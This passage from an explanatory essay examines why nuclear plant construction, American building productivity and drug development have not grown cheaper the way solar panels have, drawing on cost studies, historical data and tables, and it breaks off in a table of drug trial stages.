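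Sales, permits and panels together come to about $1.50 a watt, which is more than the smaller gap. But they explain less than $1.50 of the difference, because Australians also pay something for sales and permits. At least $0.80 of the larger gap must therefore come from labour, other equipment, overheads and profit. Even at New Jersey's rates, permits account for at most about half of the smaller gap and a quarter of the larger one.

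The installer Barry Cinnamon went to Australia to find out why solar power costs less there. According to the podcast SunCast, he concluded that American prices would still be well above Australian ones even without permit delays and other soft costs, the usual explanation for the gap. Benchmarks lend his view some support. Hirpara puts soft costs at 60% to 65% of the price of an American home system, which leaves $1.14 to $1.30 a watt for equipment, about what an Australian household pays for the entire installation.

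### Grid-connection queues for large plants

Developers of large solar farms avoid many of these costs, because one design and one set of permits can cover thousands of panels. But they must apply to connect to the grid, wait while the grid operator studies whether the lines can carry the extra power, and often pay for upgrades.

Electricity from new large solar plants cost a worldwide average of $43 per megawatt-hour in 2024 and $44 in 2025, according to International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) figures reported in PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. The American average rose much more, from $59 in 2023 to $70 in 2024. According to PV Tech, IRENA attributed this rise to permit delays, connection bottlenecks and higher costs for equipment other than panels. IRENA did not say how much of the $11 increase came from connection queues. In China,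 where manufacturers had plenty of capacity, the cost kept falling.

Waiting for a grid connection may not by itself add much to the cost of a plant that gets built. If a developer has spent 5% of a project's budget on land, studies and deposits, and pays 8% interest, a three-year wait adds about 1.3% to the total. Upgrade charges and money lost on projects that never get a connection can each add far more.

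The industry's trade association, SEIA, expects permit and connection bottlenecks to limit American solar installations to about 44 gigawatts a year despite rising demand (*Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026*, 2026). Even so, solar made up 45% of the generating capacity that the country added in the first half of 2026.

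## Why nuclear plants cost more with experience

In the United States, the cost of building a nuclear plant rose for decades while the industry gained experience. Nuclear fuel is cheap, so construction accounts for most of the cost of the electricity. Most of a plant is built on site, where thousands of workers spend years pouring concrete, welding pipes and pulling cable. A solar panel, by contrast, leaves the factory finished, and an installer only has to mount and connect it.

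### The American record

Analysts usually compare plants by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it went up in a single night and ran up no interest. In 2023 dollars, American plants cost about $1.20 to $2.40 a watt in the early 1970s and $4.70 to $11.80 by the late 1980s, according to figures in Liu's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* (2025). (A nuclear watt delivers several times as much electricity in a year as a solar one, because reactors run day and night.)

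*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) fitted an experience curve to 107 American plants and found a learning rate of −115%, meaning that cost per watt rose by 115% each time total capacity doubled. The curve can't show that experience itself raised costs, because regulations were increasing and reactors were getting larger at the same time.

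Planners still assume that costs fall with experience. Published forecasts use learning rates of 1% to 10%, and one international guideline uses a 6% saving per doubling once a design passes 8 gigawatts. Eash-Gates and colleagues therefore looked separately at the four American designs that had passed that mark, in case the industry average hid savings within individual designs. Costs rose in all four. In three, the first plant was the cheapest, and in the fourth it was among the cheapest.

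Plants of the same design shared a reactor model but were not identical, and the later ones were built under newer rules. This record therefore can't show what would happen to costs if a builder repeated exactly the same plant under fixed rules, but reusing the reactor model was clearly not enough to save money.

### Where the extra money went

For 1976 to 1987 the team could follow the money in detail, because a Department of Energy database had repeatedly priced a plant with the same Westinghouse reactor under 61 headings. The share of the increase that belongs to heading $i$ is

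$$\frac{c_{i,1987} - c_{i,1976}}{C_{1987} - C_{1976}}$$

where $c_i$ is the cost under that heading and $C$ is the cost of the whole plant. Indirect costs caused 72% of the increase. They pay for engineering offices, site supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, and none of them buys a physical part of the plant.

The 72% figure counts indirect costs, whether or not regulation caused them. A supervisor's salary is included whether the supervisor is filling in safety paperwork or looking for a missing crane. Still, the database's compilers blamed most of the rise on what they called accountability requirements, such as regulatory reviews, inspections and testing. They also listed rework, repeated design changes and low morale as causes.

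The team then took one structure apart. A containment building is the airtight shell of steel and concrete around a reactor, and its shape is simple enough to model from published drawings. For each part of it, the cost per watt is

$$\frac{\text{volume}}{\text{plant output}} \times \left(\text{materials per m}^3 + \frac{\text{hourly wage}}{\text{m}^3 \text{ installed per hour}}\right)$$

Between 1976 and 1987, the drawings stayed the same, but workers installed 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour. At a given wage, the drop in concrete installation doubled the labour cost of each cubic metre of concrete.

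Between 1987 and 2017, the steel containment shell became five times as thick, which contributed more than any other factor to the rise in cost. The newer design, Westinghouse's AP1000, relies on natural air flow to cool the containment in an emergency, so the shell has to stand apart from the concrete and carry its own loads. To offset the cost of the extra steel, crews would have had to install it about ten times as fast. The cost model may slightly overstate the AP1000's cost, because it counts the thicker shell but not any savings on equipment elsewhere in the plant.

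The cost of the containment building roughly doubled over the whole period. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase to research and redesign, about 30% to safety staff and procedures that interrupted work on site, and the remaining 40% or so to work that got worse for reasons such as a poor supply of tools. They had to judge the cause of each change, so these shares are rough. The building's direct costs are only 3% or 4% of a plant's total.

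In the same model, automated concrete work and better-planned steel placement would cut the 2017 cost by 34%, which would still leave it 30% above the 1976 level.

### How a design change becomes rework, idle labour and interest

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) traces how a mistake in a component's drawing raises the cost of a plant. When the supplier finds the mistake, it returns the drawing and its factory loses time. The component arrives late, so the installation crew has to wait, and the owner pays for those hours as well as for the designers' corrections. Meanwhile, interest builds up on everything already spent. If the owner has borrowed $4 billion at 8%, a year's delay costs $320 million in interest, even if no work is done.

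A change made after the concrete has set costs even more. Workers must tear out what they built, rebuild it and have an inspector approve it, while electricians and pipefitters wait to get into the room.

Waiting was a large part of the problem on American sites. In one set of interviews that Eash-Gates and colleagues cite, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because materials or tools were missing, work areas were overcrowded or crews got in each other's way. Output per hour fell five to six times as fast in nuclear construction as in American construction generally.

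Forsyth and colleagues put numbers on this chain by comparing two versions of a plant that entered service in 1987. The well-run version cost $1.46 billion overnight in 1987 dollars and took 72 months. The median version cost $2.53 billion and took 98. Their formula for the increase in direct costs is

$$(R - 1)(\text{materials} + \text{equipment}) + \left(\frac{R}{p} - 1\right)\text{labour}$$

Here $R$ is the amount of work done relative to the amount needed, and $p$ is output per hour relative to the well-run project. The team set $R$ at 1.33 and $p$ at 0.75. Materials and equipment then cost 33% more, but labour costs 77% more because workers do a third more work at three-quarters of the well-run project's pace. Rework and slow work add about 17 months to the schedule, and the team attributed the other nine months of delay to late deliveries. Of the total overrun, rework accounts for 48%,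 slow work for 30%, interest for 18% and late deliveries for 4%.

Interest looks small here because the model uses a rate of 4%, far below what utilities paid in the 1980s. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, interest made up about 35% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65% for those begun a decade later. At those shares, a plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion would have cost about $1.5 billion in total in the first case and $2.9 billion in the second.

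### Whether rising costs are intrinsic to nuclear power

France seemed to have everything that the American industry lacked. One state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered standard reactors in bulk and managed construction with its own engineers, regulation was stable and opponents had little influence. Costs rose anyway, as Grubler found in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (2012):

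| Reactor series | Reactors | Construction period | Average time to build | Thousand francs per kilowatt (1998 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 (900 MW) | 6 | 1971–1979 | 63 months | 4.9 |
| CP1 (900 MW) | 18 | 1974–1985 | 65 months | 5.5 |
| CP2 (900 MW) | 10 | 1976–1987 | 67 months | 6.5 |
| P4 (1,300 MW) | 8 | 1977–1986 | 78 months | 6.9 |
| P'4 (1,300 MW) | 12 | 1979–1993 | 90 months | 8.4 |
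| N4 (1,500 MW) | 4 | 1984–1999 | 126 months | 11.0–13.3 |

Grubler doubts that safety explains much of the cost increase. EDF wanted larger reactors, French manufacturers wanted more French parts, and the state research agency wanted technological leadership, so France moved away from the American design it had started with. More fundamentally, he suspects that costs rise because each reactor is an enormous, complicated project, which gives builders few chances to repeat the same task, and because operating experience keeps revealing problems that make the next design more complicated.

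His explanation that design changes raised costs does not quite fit his own table. The three 900-megawatt series were nearly the same reactor, yet their cost rose by a third. If that estimate is right, costs were climbing before France changed the design much. But he had to infer it from yearly spending totals because EDF did not publish costs for each reactor.

*Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) uses figures that France's national audit office published in 2012. It finds a smaller overall rise, with costs falling as builders repeated reactors of the same size and type. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects that the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs and reported only combined figures for pairs of reactors. The omitted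 €10 billion, out of €83 billion, is too little to decide the trend unless it fell mostly on the later plants. Whether French builders learned to build the same design for less is still unsettled.

The *Reply* responded to a broader challenge from Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, who had collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those ever built. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear think tank where two of them worked, concludes that there is "no inherent cost escalation trend". Costs fell for early American reactors, rose only mildly in several countries and fell steadily in South Korea.

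Koomey and colleagues gave little weight to the early American decline. Many of those reactors were demonstration plants of a few tens of megawatts, whose costs are a poor guide to those of 1,000-megawatt plants. Costs in the other countries mostly rose from the 1970s onwards, and the Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility without an independent audit. Koomey and colleagues also objected to leaving out interest, which builds up during construction, because long construction is one of nuclear power's main problems. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) answered in *Apples and oranges* that interest rates differ so much between countries and decades that including interest would hide any trend in the cost of construction itself.

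Overnight cost is the better measure of whether builders are improving, but a utility deciding whether to order a reactor needs the full cost, including interest. The choice of measure probably matters little in South Korea, because most reactors there were built too quickly for interest to reverse the trend. The lack of an audit is a more serious weakness in the South Korean data.

The policy researcher Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the cost of Korean reactors, in 2023 dollars, fell from $4.90 a watt for the first, begun in 1972, to $2.40 for two begun in 1997, or by just under 3% a year. A single company designed, built and ran the plants, repeating one standard design. Reactors of a larger design, begun between 2008 and 2013, cost $2.50 to $2.90 a watt and took longer to build, partly because of a scandal over the certification of parts.

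The cost of building nuclear plants in China halved by the early 2000s and has stayed roughly level since, according to *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025). Chinese plants usually take five or six years to build, about half as long as French or American ones. The researchers credit stable rules, state support and, above all, replacing imported parts with Chinese ones, some of which cost half as much.

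A country can make that kind of saving only once. Liu warns that the reductions came mostly with the first several units and that building more of the same design did not necessarily make it much cheaper. China's newer designs, many of them still under construction, are pushing costs up again.

South Korea and China are good evidence that nuclear costs don't have to rise as they did in America, but they don't give much reason to think reactor costs can fall as steeply as those of solar panels. In the two most favourable national records, cost roughly halved and then levelled off, whereas panels kept getting cheaper for more than four decades. Grubler's argument is still partly right, because the technology seems to limit how much builders can learn, even if it doesn't force costs upward.

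### Safety rules, designs, skills and contracts

American regulation changed abruptly in July 1971, when a federal appeals court decided *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). The commission licensed nuclear plants, and until shortly before then it had assessed only their radiation hazards. The ruling required it to weigh a broad range of ordinary environmental effects at every plant, as Resources (1971) reported. The commission stopped issuing licences for 18 months while it rewrote its procedures, according to Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*. Pielke cites a count of 88 affected reactors, some already under construction. He also cites an increase in the commission's design and construction guides from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

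The ruling surely added cost, but it can't have started the rise. In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) found that costs stopped falling and began to rise in seven countries in the late 1960s and 1970s, and six of those countries were outside the American court's jurisdiction. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1971 review listed late delivery of components as a major cause. Davis (2018), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3*, links the late deliveries to a surge in orders at the end of the 1960s.

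In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and regulators imposed further changes on unfinished plants. Pielke reports that plants under construction then had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of plants finished earlier. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the accident, because projects already in trouble were more likely to be unfinished in 1979. Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs but note that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before it.

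Rules also don't explain why plants built under the same regulator differed so much. The median plant in the 1987 comparison had an overnight cost 74% higher than the well-run one. St. Lucie 2 in Florida, one of the last reactors of that era, took only six years to build and cost about $4.30 a watt.

Loss of skills can't explain the cost increases of the 1970s, when American builders had more nuclear work than ever. It matters far more for recent projects, which followed a gap of about 30 years in construction. Design changes raised costs in both periods. Crews can't apply some of what they have learned to a new design, and changing a design partway through construction also makes them redo work.

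Contracts help explain why the companies on a site don't stop the waste. In the model by Forsyth and colleagues, designers and managers cause 41% of the overrun, construction subcontractors 26%, the regulator 22% and equipment suppliers 11%. These shares are illustrative, not measured. The regulator's share, for example, comes from assuming that it caused all the rework due to unfinished designs.

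The mismatch between blame and payment is more robust. Lenders collect extra interest on delays they didn't cause, and regulators who cause delays may not receive any of the extra money, so for some of the other companies, the share they receive almost inevitably differs from their share of the blame. Under a fixed-price contract, a subcontractor loses money when another company's drawing is late, and it may sue. Under a cost-plus contract, which pays a company's costs plus a percentage, it makes more profit when the job costs more.

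Utilities can avoid some of this by managing construction themselves. Forsyth and colleagues cite a federal study that found overnight costs were 35% lower when the owner managed construction. Some of that gap may exist because only the most capable utilities tried it, but South Korea, China and France also concentrated these roles in one or a few organisations.

Low borrowing costs also help, and Nye's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* lists them among the advantages of China's state-owned developers. Cheap finance makes delays less expensive, but it doesn't prevent the mistakes that cause them.

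### Vogtle and small reactors

Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, both AP1000s, are the only American reactors started and finished this century. They cost about $35 billion, or $15.70 a watt, with interest, against an early estimate of $14 billion. Their overnight cost, which excludes interest, was $10.80 a watt, which is high but within the range of the late 1980s. The owners of V.C. Summer, a sister project in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

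According to Pielke's summary of the Department of Energy's 2024 account, engineering at Vogtle was incomplete when construction began, factory-made modules arrived late or unfinished, some components failed 40% to 80% of their tests, and the workforce had little nuclear experience. Licensing reforms of 2025 and 2026 may speed up approvals, but they would not have fixed most of these problems. The second reactor cost less than the first, which is evidence of learning at an American site, though two reactors are too few to establish a learning rate.

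Estimates for the next American plants are much lower than Vogtle's cost, and they rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Plants | Overnight cost per watt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean reactors begun 2008–2013 | $2.50–$2.90 | Built, but without an independent audit |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | $10.80 | Built |
| First American plant of a new design, if well run | $6.20 | Department of Energy estimate |
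| Later American plants of that design | $3.60 | Level needed for wide use |

In the passage that Pielke quotes, the department wrote that costs "may need to approach" the last figure before companies order reactors in large numbers, not that costs would fall that far. It also suggested that reaching the best achievable cost might take 10 to 20 reactors. Getting from $6.20 to $3.60 within that number requires a learning rate of 12% to 15%, higher than the published forecasts and far from the American track record. Starting from Vogtle's actual cost, the required rate is 22% to 28%, about what solar panels achieved.

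Developers of small modular reactors, which typically produce up to 300 megawatts, hope to reach such rates by making the main parts of many identical units in factories. In September 2025, Liu wrote that most were still paper designs and far more expensive than large reactors. Claims about the cost of the fiftieth unit are therefore projections. The evidence from finished plants comes from modules for large reactors, and it is discouraging. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the AP1000's prefabricated steel-and-concrete sections did not raise productivity above that of earlier plants, because crews still had to weld, connect and inspect them on site.

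Small reactors also lose economies of scale. Engineers often assume that a plant's cost rises with the 0.6 power of its capacity, which would make a reactor a quarter as large cost 74% more per watt. With a learning rate of 10%, the top of the published range, a factory would have to build about 38 small reactors before their cost per watt fell to that of the first large one.

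## Why construction productivity stagnated

Houses and offices haven't become cheaper to build either, even though they don't need a reactor's safety systems and builders put up far more of them. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) used a builders' cost guide to price the same basic American house over time. After inflation, it cost 18% more to build in 2021 than in 1985. Labour accounts for about half the cost of building a house, which is why much of the debate is about labour productivity (output per worker or per hour).

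### Output per worker since 1970

*The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) found that value added per American construction worker (the industry's output minus what it buys from other industries, divided by its number of workers) was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, after inflation. The Richmond Fed's *Five Decades of Decline* puts the fall at a little over 30%. Through the 1950s and much of the 1960s, value added per worker had grown faster in construction than in the economy as a whole. Manufacturing workers also assemble heavy objects from parts, but their productivity rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020. Construction has also lagged in other countries, though less severely. Across 29 of them, construction productivity grew by an average of 0.4% a year from 1996 to 2019, compared with 1.6% for their whole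 economies.

A lack of investment doesn't explain the American decline. Since 1950 the industry's stock of buildings, machines and other capital has grown slightly faster than the economy's, both in total and per worker. The record for software and research also gives little reason to expect digital tools to change the trend. Before 1970, construction productivity was growing, although official statistics recorded no software or research capital in the industry. Construction firms then accumulated such capital faster than other industries did, though from almost nothing, and productivity fell.

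The size of the decline depends heavily on how statisticians adjust for inflation:

$$\text{labour productivity} = \frac{\text{value added in current dollars} \div \text{price index}}{\text{number of workers}}$$

In the 1950s and 1960s, construction prices and general prices both rose by about 2.4% a year. After 1970, construction prices rose by 5.5% a year and general prices by 3.4%. Over 50 years, that difference made construction about 2.7 times as expensive relative to everything else. When Goolsbee and Syverson adjusted for inflation with the general price index rather than the construction index, the decline in measured construction productivity disappeared, and the industry nearly kept pace with the economy. Critics of the official figures therefore suspect that buildings improved and that statisticians counted some of the improvement as inflation.

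Goolsbee and Syverson looked for ordinary reasons why construction prices might have risen so fast. Material prices had followed general inflation, wages had risen only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than elsewhere, and profit margins had hardly changed. The remaining explanations were that builders were using more labour and materials for each building or that the price index was wrong.

The paper's most convincing evidence comes from counting homes, which avoids the need for a price index. Between the early 1990s and the late 2010s, the number of houses completed per worker each year fell from 2.63 to 2.35, and the number of apartments fell from 10.6 to 10.0. But houses also got larger. Measured in square feet, output per worker rose by about 0.5% a year for houses and had no clear trend for apartments. Together, these figures show stagnation rather than collapse.

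The finding on materials is weaker evidence because it also depends on the construction price index, which is used to calculate output. Output per unit of materials rose until the late 1960s and then declined for half a century. This suggests that builders became less efficient at using materials, but a faulty index could produce the same decline.

In many industries, efficient producers take business from inefficient ones, but construction censuses from 1972 to 2017 show no such shift between states. States with high output per worker did not go on to gain a larger share of national construction, and they may have lost some. Geography is one likely reason, since an efficient car factory can sell its cars anywhere but a Texas building crew can't sell houses in Boston. Building booms could also distort the comparison, because a state in a boom has high output per worker and then loses market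 share when the boom ends.

### How much of the decline is mismeasurement

A team at the Bureau of Labor Statistics took a narrower approach. Sveikauskas, Rowe and colleagues, in *Productivity Growth in Construction*, studied only the four types of construction that had reliable price indices. For housing, they also adjusted for the boom and crash of the 2000s. They found growth in all four:

| Type of construction | Period | Yearly growth, builders' own workers | Yearly growth, including subcontractors |
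|---|---|---|---|
| Single-family houses | 1987–2014 | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Apartment buildings | 1987–2014 | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| Highways and bridges | 2002–2014 | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| Industrial buildings | 2006–2014 | 2.3% | 2.7% |

The last column is the better guide because it accounts for subcontractors' hours. Without those hours, a builder who subcontracts work seems more productive. The four types made up only 19% of construction output in 2012, and the team warned that repair work and specialist contractors might have done worse. Labour had also moved towards less productive kinds of construction, which can lower the whole industry's productivity even if no single trade gets worse. This shift alone took 0.4 percentage points a year off the industry's productivity growth.

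In *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, Garcia and Molloy (2023) tested whether unmeasured quality improvements could account for the decline. In one test, they priced houses with fixed features, including roof type and kitchen worktop material. The cost rose about as fast as the official index for new houses, which suggests that the index missed little improvement in quality. In another, they assumed, very generously, that every house from the 1980s was low quality and every house from the 2010s was high quality. Even this assumption explained only about 0.6 percentage points a year of the rise in house prices. They concluded that unmeasured quality improvements cause the official figures to understate productivity growth in the whole industry by at most 0.5 percentage points a year.

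Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, makes a somewhat larger correction, partly because statisticians have used a housing price index for other kinds of building. Her correction reduces the estimated fall in output per hour between 1990 and 2024 from 1.0% a year to 0.3%, or from 29% to 10% over the whole period. Productivity in the wider economy has grown by about 1.6% a year since 1965, so construction lags far behind on either figure.

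The hours of labour needed to build each square foot of a house have also hardly changed since the 1960s, even though builders have gained power tools, ready-made roof trusses and prefabricated windows since the middle of the century. *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025) cites a government study that found builders needed 85 hours per 100 square feet in 1962 and 82 in 1969. Modern estimates put the figure at about 86.5. The comparison is rough because the modern figure comes from estimating guides. Today's houses also have more bathrooms, better insulation and more metal ties to resist wind and earthquakes, so builders probably get more done in an hour than they did in 1962.

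### Why building work is hard to improve

Potter, an infrastructure researcher at the Institute for Progress think tank, blames much of the stagnation on the nature of the work. Factories become efficient by repeating the same steps, but building sites differ in slope, soil, climate and the position of water and power lines. The United States also has about 20,000 local authorities that issue building permits, each with its own requirements.

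Production runs are short as well. American builders complete about a million single-family houses a year, while Americans buy about 15 million cars and 100 billion aluminium cans. The work of building those houses is also split among many firms. A single large factory couldn't easily replace these firms, because large building parts are so expensive to move that most housing factories sell only within about a day's drive.

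Cheap materials limit the savings further. Timber, plasterboard and concrete already come from efficient factories and are among the cheapest manufactured goods per pound. Suppose a house costs $300,000 to build, half for materials and half for labour. If builders doubled their labour productivity and wages stayed the same, the cost would fall by 25%, to $225,000. A second doubling would save only another $37,500, and further gains could not bring the cost below $150,000 without cheaper materials. Buyers would save a smaller percentage, because construction makes up only about 60% of the price of a new American house. Potter and Syverson (2025) found in *Building Costs and House Prices* that building costs have never explained much of the variation in American house prices.

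Subcontracting makes new methods risky. Separate firms lay the foundations, put up the frame and install the pipes, often from drawings that leave many details to each trade's usual practice. A builder who adopts a new wall system has to pay for more detailed drawings and train several crews. If the electricians don't know how to run cables through the new walls, the project may lose the time it saved on framing. On nuclear sites, one crew's delay similarly left others idle.

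These obstacles help explain why construction productivity improves slowly, but they don't explain why it improved faster before 1970, because sites varied and building parts were bulky in 1955 too.

### Land-use rules and small builders

D'Amico and colleagues traced the number of homes started per construction worker back to 1900. It was roughly flat until the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970 and then fell sharply. During the rise it often grew faster than the number of cars built per car worker. The largest builders of the 1960s built thousands of houses on single tracts of more than 5,000 acres.

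The fall after 1970 looks worse in this series than it was, because the series divides new homes by all construction workers, including those who renovate old ones. Potter notes that renovation's share of residential construction spending has roughly doubled since 1970, to nearly half. New houses also became larger, which a count of homes doesn't reflect. The earlier rise is strong evidence that home building can become more productive, even if some of that rise was a recovery from the Depression.

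The team's explanation starts with local planning rules, which spread at about the time productivity began to fall. A large project affects more neighbours and is less likely to win approval, so builders propose smaller ones. Small projects also keep firms small, because 100 sites of two houses are harder to supervise than two sites of 100. Small firms then have less reason to invest in better methods. A machine that costs $1 million and saves $2,000 a house pays for itself in one year at a firm that builds 500 houses annually, but takes 25 years at a firm that builds 20. Rules that make an industry expensive to enter tend to make firms larger instead, because large firms can spread the cost of compliance over more output.

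American home builders are small. Firms with fewer than five employees account for about 40% of employment in single-family home construction, but only 2% in manufacturing. Home-building firms with at least 500 employees produce four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. Researchers calculate that American home builders would be about 60% more productive with manufacturing's mix of firm sizes, assuming that size itself causes half of the relationship between size and productivity.

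That would be a very large gain, but it depends on the assumption that being larger makes firms more productive. Efficient firms also tend to grow, and large builders may look more productive partly because they subcontract more of the work. Comparing places directly shows a much smaller effect. Where rules are stricter by about as much as San Francisco's are than Atlanta's, revenue per construction employee is about 5% lower. This comparison could miss some of the damage, because if strict rules across much of the country discouraged firms from developing better tools, builders in Atlanta would lack those tools too. Construction patents per employee fell after 1970 while manufacturing patents soared, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

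American construction productivity has fallen by 0.6% a year since 1965, while productivity in the wider economy has grown by 1.6% a year, a gap of 2.2 percentage points. Peng estimates that since the 1960s tighter regulation has taken 0.7 points a year off construction productivity growth, almost as much as the 0.8 points that new technology added. In other industries, technology added 1 to 1.3 points. On her figures, regulation explains about a third of the gap, and weaker technological progress explains between a tenth and a quarter.

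Sveikauskas and colleagues estimate the effect of regulation at only 0.1 points a year, while Peng estimates it at 0.7. Sveikauskas and colleagues compared yearly changes in American states, measuring regulation by the share of appeal court cases that mentioned land use, whereas Peng compared countries. Garcia and Molloy think yearly state figures are too noisy to reveal a slow effect. In their own data for 1980 to 2019, productivity did worse in metropolitan areas with tighter rules, and long permit waits had the strongest link to poor growth. The true effect is therefore probably larger than 0.1 points, but countries differ in so many ways that 0.7 is hard to trust as a precise figure.

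### Attempts to build houses in factories

If building sites are the problem, an obvious remedy is to move the work into factories. In 1969 the American government launched Operation Breakthrough to bring mass production to housing, under George Romney, a housing secretary who had previously run a car company. Potter's history, which D'Amico and colleagues cite, describes the programme as a failure in its title. According to Goldman Sachs, prefabricated homes have fallen from about a third of new American housing at their peak in the 1960s to 5% now.

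Katerra, an American start-up, came closest to copying the technology industry's methods. Its staff designed buildings in software and converted the files into instructions for factory machines. According to de Valence, who writes about the economics of construction, Katerra raised about $2.2 billion, grew to 7,500 employees in six years and bought more than a dozen firms of architects and contractors. By 2020 it was investing in housing developments to create demand for its products. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2021, after cost overruns during the pandemic. The CMI Group, a Canadian mortgage company, notes that some people blamed too many products and badly integrated acquisitions, but adds that Katerra's factories struggled to compete with ordinary builders.

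A housing factory has to save a lot of labour to break even. Workers must divide each house into pieces that fit on a lorry, strengthen the pieces for the journey and join them again on site. The factory also has to pay its fixed costs when demand falls. Overheads of $20 million a year come to $20,000 per house if it makes 1,000 houses, but $50,000 if a slump cuts output to 400. A conventional builder can hire fewer subcontractors in a slump. JPMorganChase adds that financing is difficult because housing factories ask for deposits early, while construction loans usually release money as work proceeds on site.

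Mobile homes are the main American success of factory-built housing. Vernon, in an undated blog post, puts their cost at $50 to $60 per square foot, against a little over $100 for a house built on site. Some of that saving comes from cheaper finishes rather than factory production. Manufacturers run dozens of small plants around the country to keep delivery distances short, and the work inside looks much like ordinary building, with few robots. A single federal building code has covered these homes since 1976, so differing local codes can't be what keeps the plants small. Factory production seems to have given mobile homes a large one-off saving without making their cost keep falling quickly.

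Evidence from Sweden gives only limited support to the view, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, endorsed in an interview, that building on site was why American productivity was down. Enthusiasts for prefabrication usually point to Sweden, where factories produce about 85% of single-family houses. *Should US homebuilders emulate Sweden?* examines Swedish price and cost statistics and finds little sign that prefabrication has raised productivity or cut costs for these houses, though the evidence for apartments is somewhat better. The CMI Group, citing Potter, adds that Swedish factory-built houses cost more than conventional American ones. That comparison is not decisive because wages and building standards differ, but if Sweden had moved most of its house building onto manufacturing's cost curve decades ago, it should have a clear cost advantage by now.

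Building in factories reliably saves time. In Canada, Building Excellence's *Modular math* (2026) found that modular construction was faster, but that it was "not universally true" that it reduced construction costs. Faster completion reduces interest costs and brings in income sooner, which may justify modular construction for a hotel or apartment block even if the building costs the same.

American builders have also moved work into factories piece by piece, and now buy finished roof trusses, windows and other components to assemble on site. Pro Builder reports that a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, found that this approach brought some savings and better quality. A truck can carry a stack of trusses far more easily than a finished room, and a builder can order trusses for one house without having to keep a factory busy.

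### Software and robots by 2026

Construction firms have adopted some digital tools but spend little on them. Construction Briefing's *7 things that are blocking productivity gains in construction* cites a McKinsey estimate that construction firms have historically put less than 1% of revenue into information technology. Architects now draw in three dimensions, and their software can prevent rework by detecting, for example, a pipe that would run through a beam before anyone builds either. Yet Garcia and Molloy concluded that the savings from design software, nail guns and prefabricated parts were modest or offset by other rising costs.

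Construction productivity stagnated partly because software that speeds up drawings and permit applications mainly affects a minority of the costs. Materials and labour typically make up more than 60% of the cost of developing housing in California, according to the Terner Center (2026), and the remainder also includes expenses such as fees and interest.

The industry's overall productivity figures had not improved by the end of 2025. By official measures, American construction productivity fell by 0.3% a year between 2019 and 2023. Zarenski (2026), a construction analyst, found that the volume of work fell by 4% in the first ten months of 2025 while the number of jobs rose by 0.5%, which means output per job fell by about 4.5%. Firms often keep workers during a downturn, so the drop doesn't show that their methods got worse, but any gains from new technology were too small to offset the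 slump.

In early 2026, robots that print concrete walls were still used only on small projects. The trade magazine Offsite Builder presented the Toronto company Horizon Legacy as a success for completing 26 homes, with 30 more under way.

Even a perfect robot for one trade would save only a small share of the industry's labour. In Sveikauskas and colleagues' figures for 2012, masonry contractors accounted for 2.2% of American construction hours, drywall and insulation contractors for 3.4%, and painters for 4.7%. If robots did all of this work for free, the industry would save about 10% of its hours, or perhaps 5% of the cost of a typical house. Electricians, plumbers and heating installers accounted for nearly 23% of hours, and much of their work involves fitting pipes and cables into cramped spaces that differ from one building to the next.

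## Why drug development became less efficient

Drug companies gained far more powerful tools than builders did, yet between 1950 and 2010 their research became about a hundred times less efficient. Chemists learned to make compounds hundreds of times faster, and the cost of reading DNA fell even faster than the cost of a transistor. These tools mostly speed up early laboratory work, but companies spend most of their research money on human trials and on drugs that fail.

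### From target to approval

Most projects start with a target, usually a protein that researchers hope to block or activate to treat a disease. Chemists test large collections of compounds to find a few that act on it. They then modify the best ones until the compounds are strong enough, reach the right part of the body and do no obvious harm. This discovery work typically takes four or five years. According to *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*, fewer than 1% of projects at the research stage lead to an approved drug.

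A promising compound then goes through safety tests, mostly in animals, and three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly checks safety and dose, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in enough patients to convince a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated what each stage typically involved between 2000 and 2018:

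| Stage | Patients per trial | Time until the next stage | Cost per drug (2018 dollars) | Drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and laboratory tests | – | 31 months | $12 million | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 51 | 17 months | $7 million | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 235 | 27 months | $21 million | 36% |
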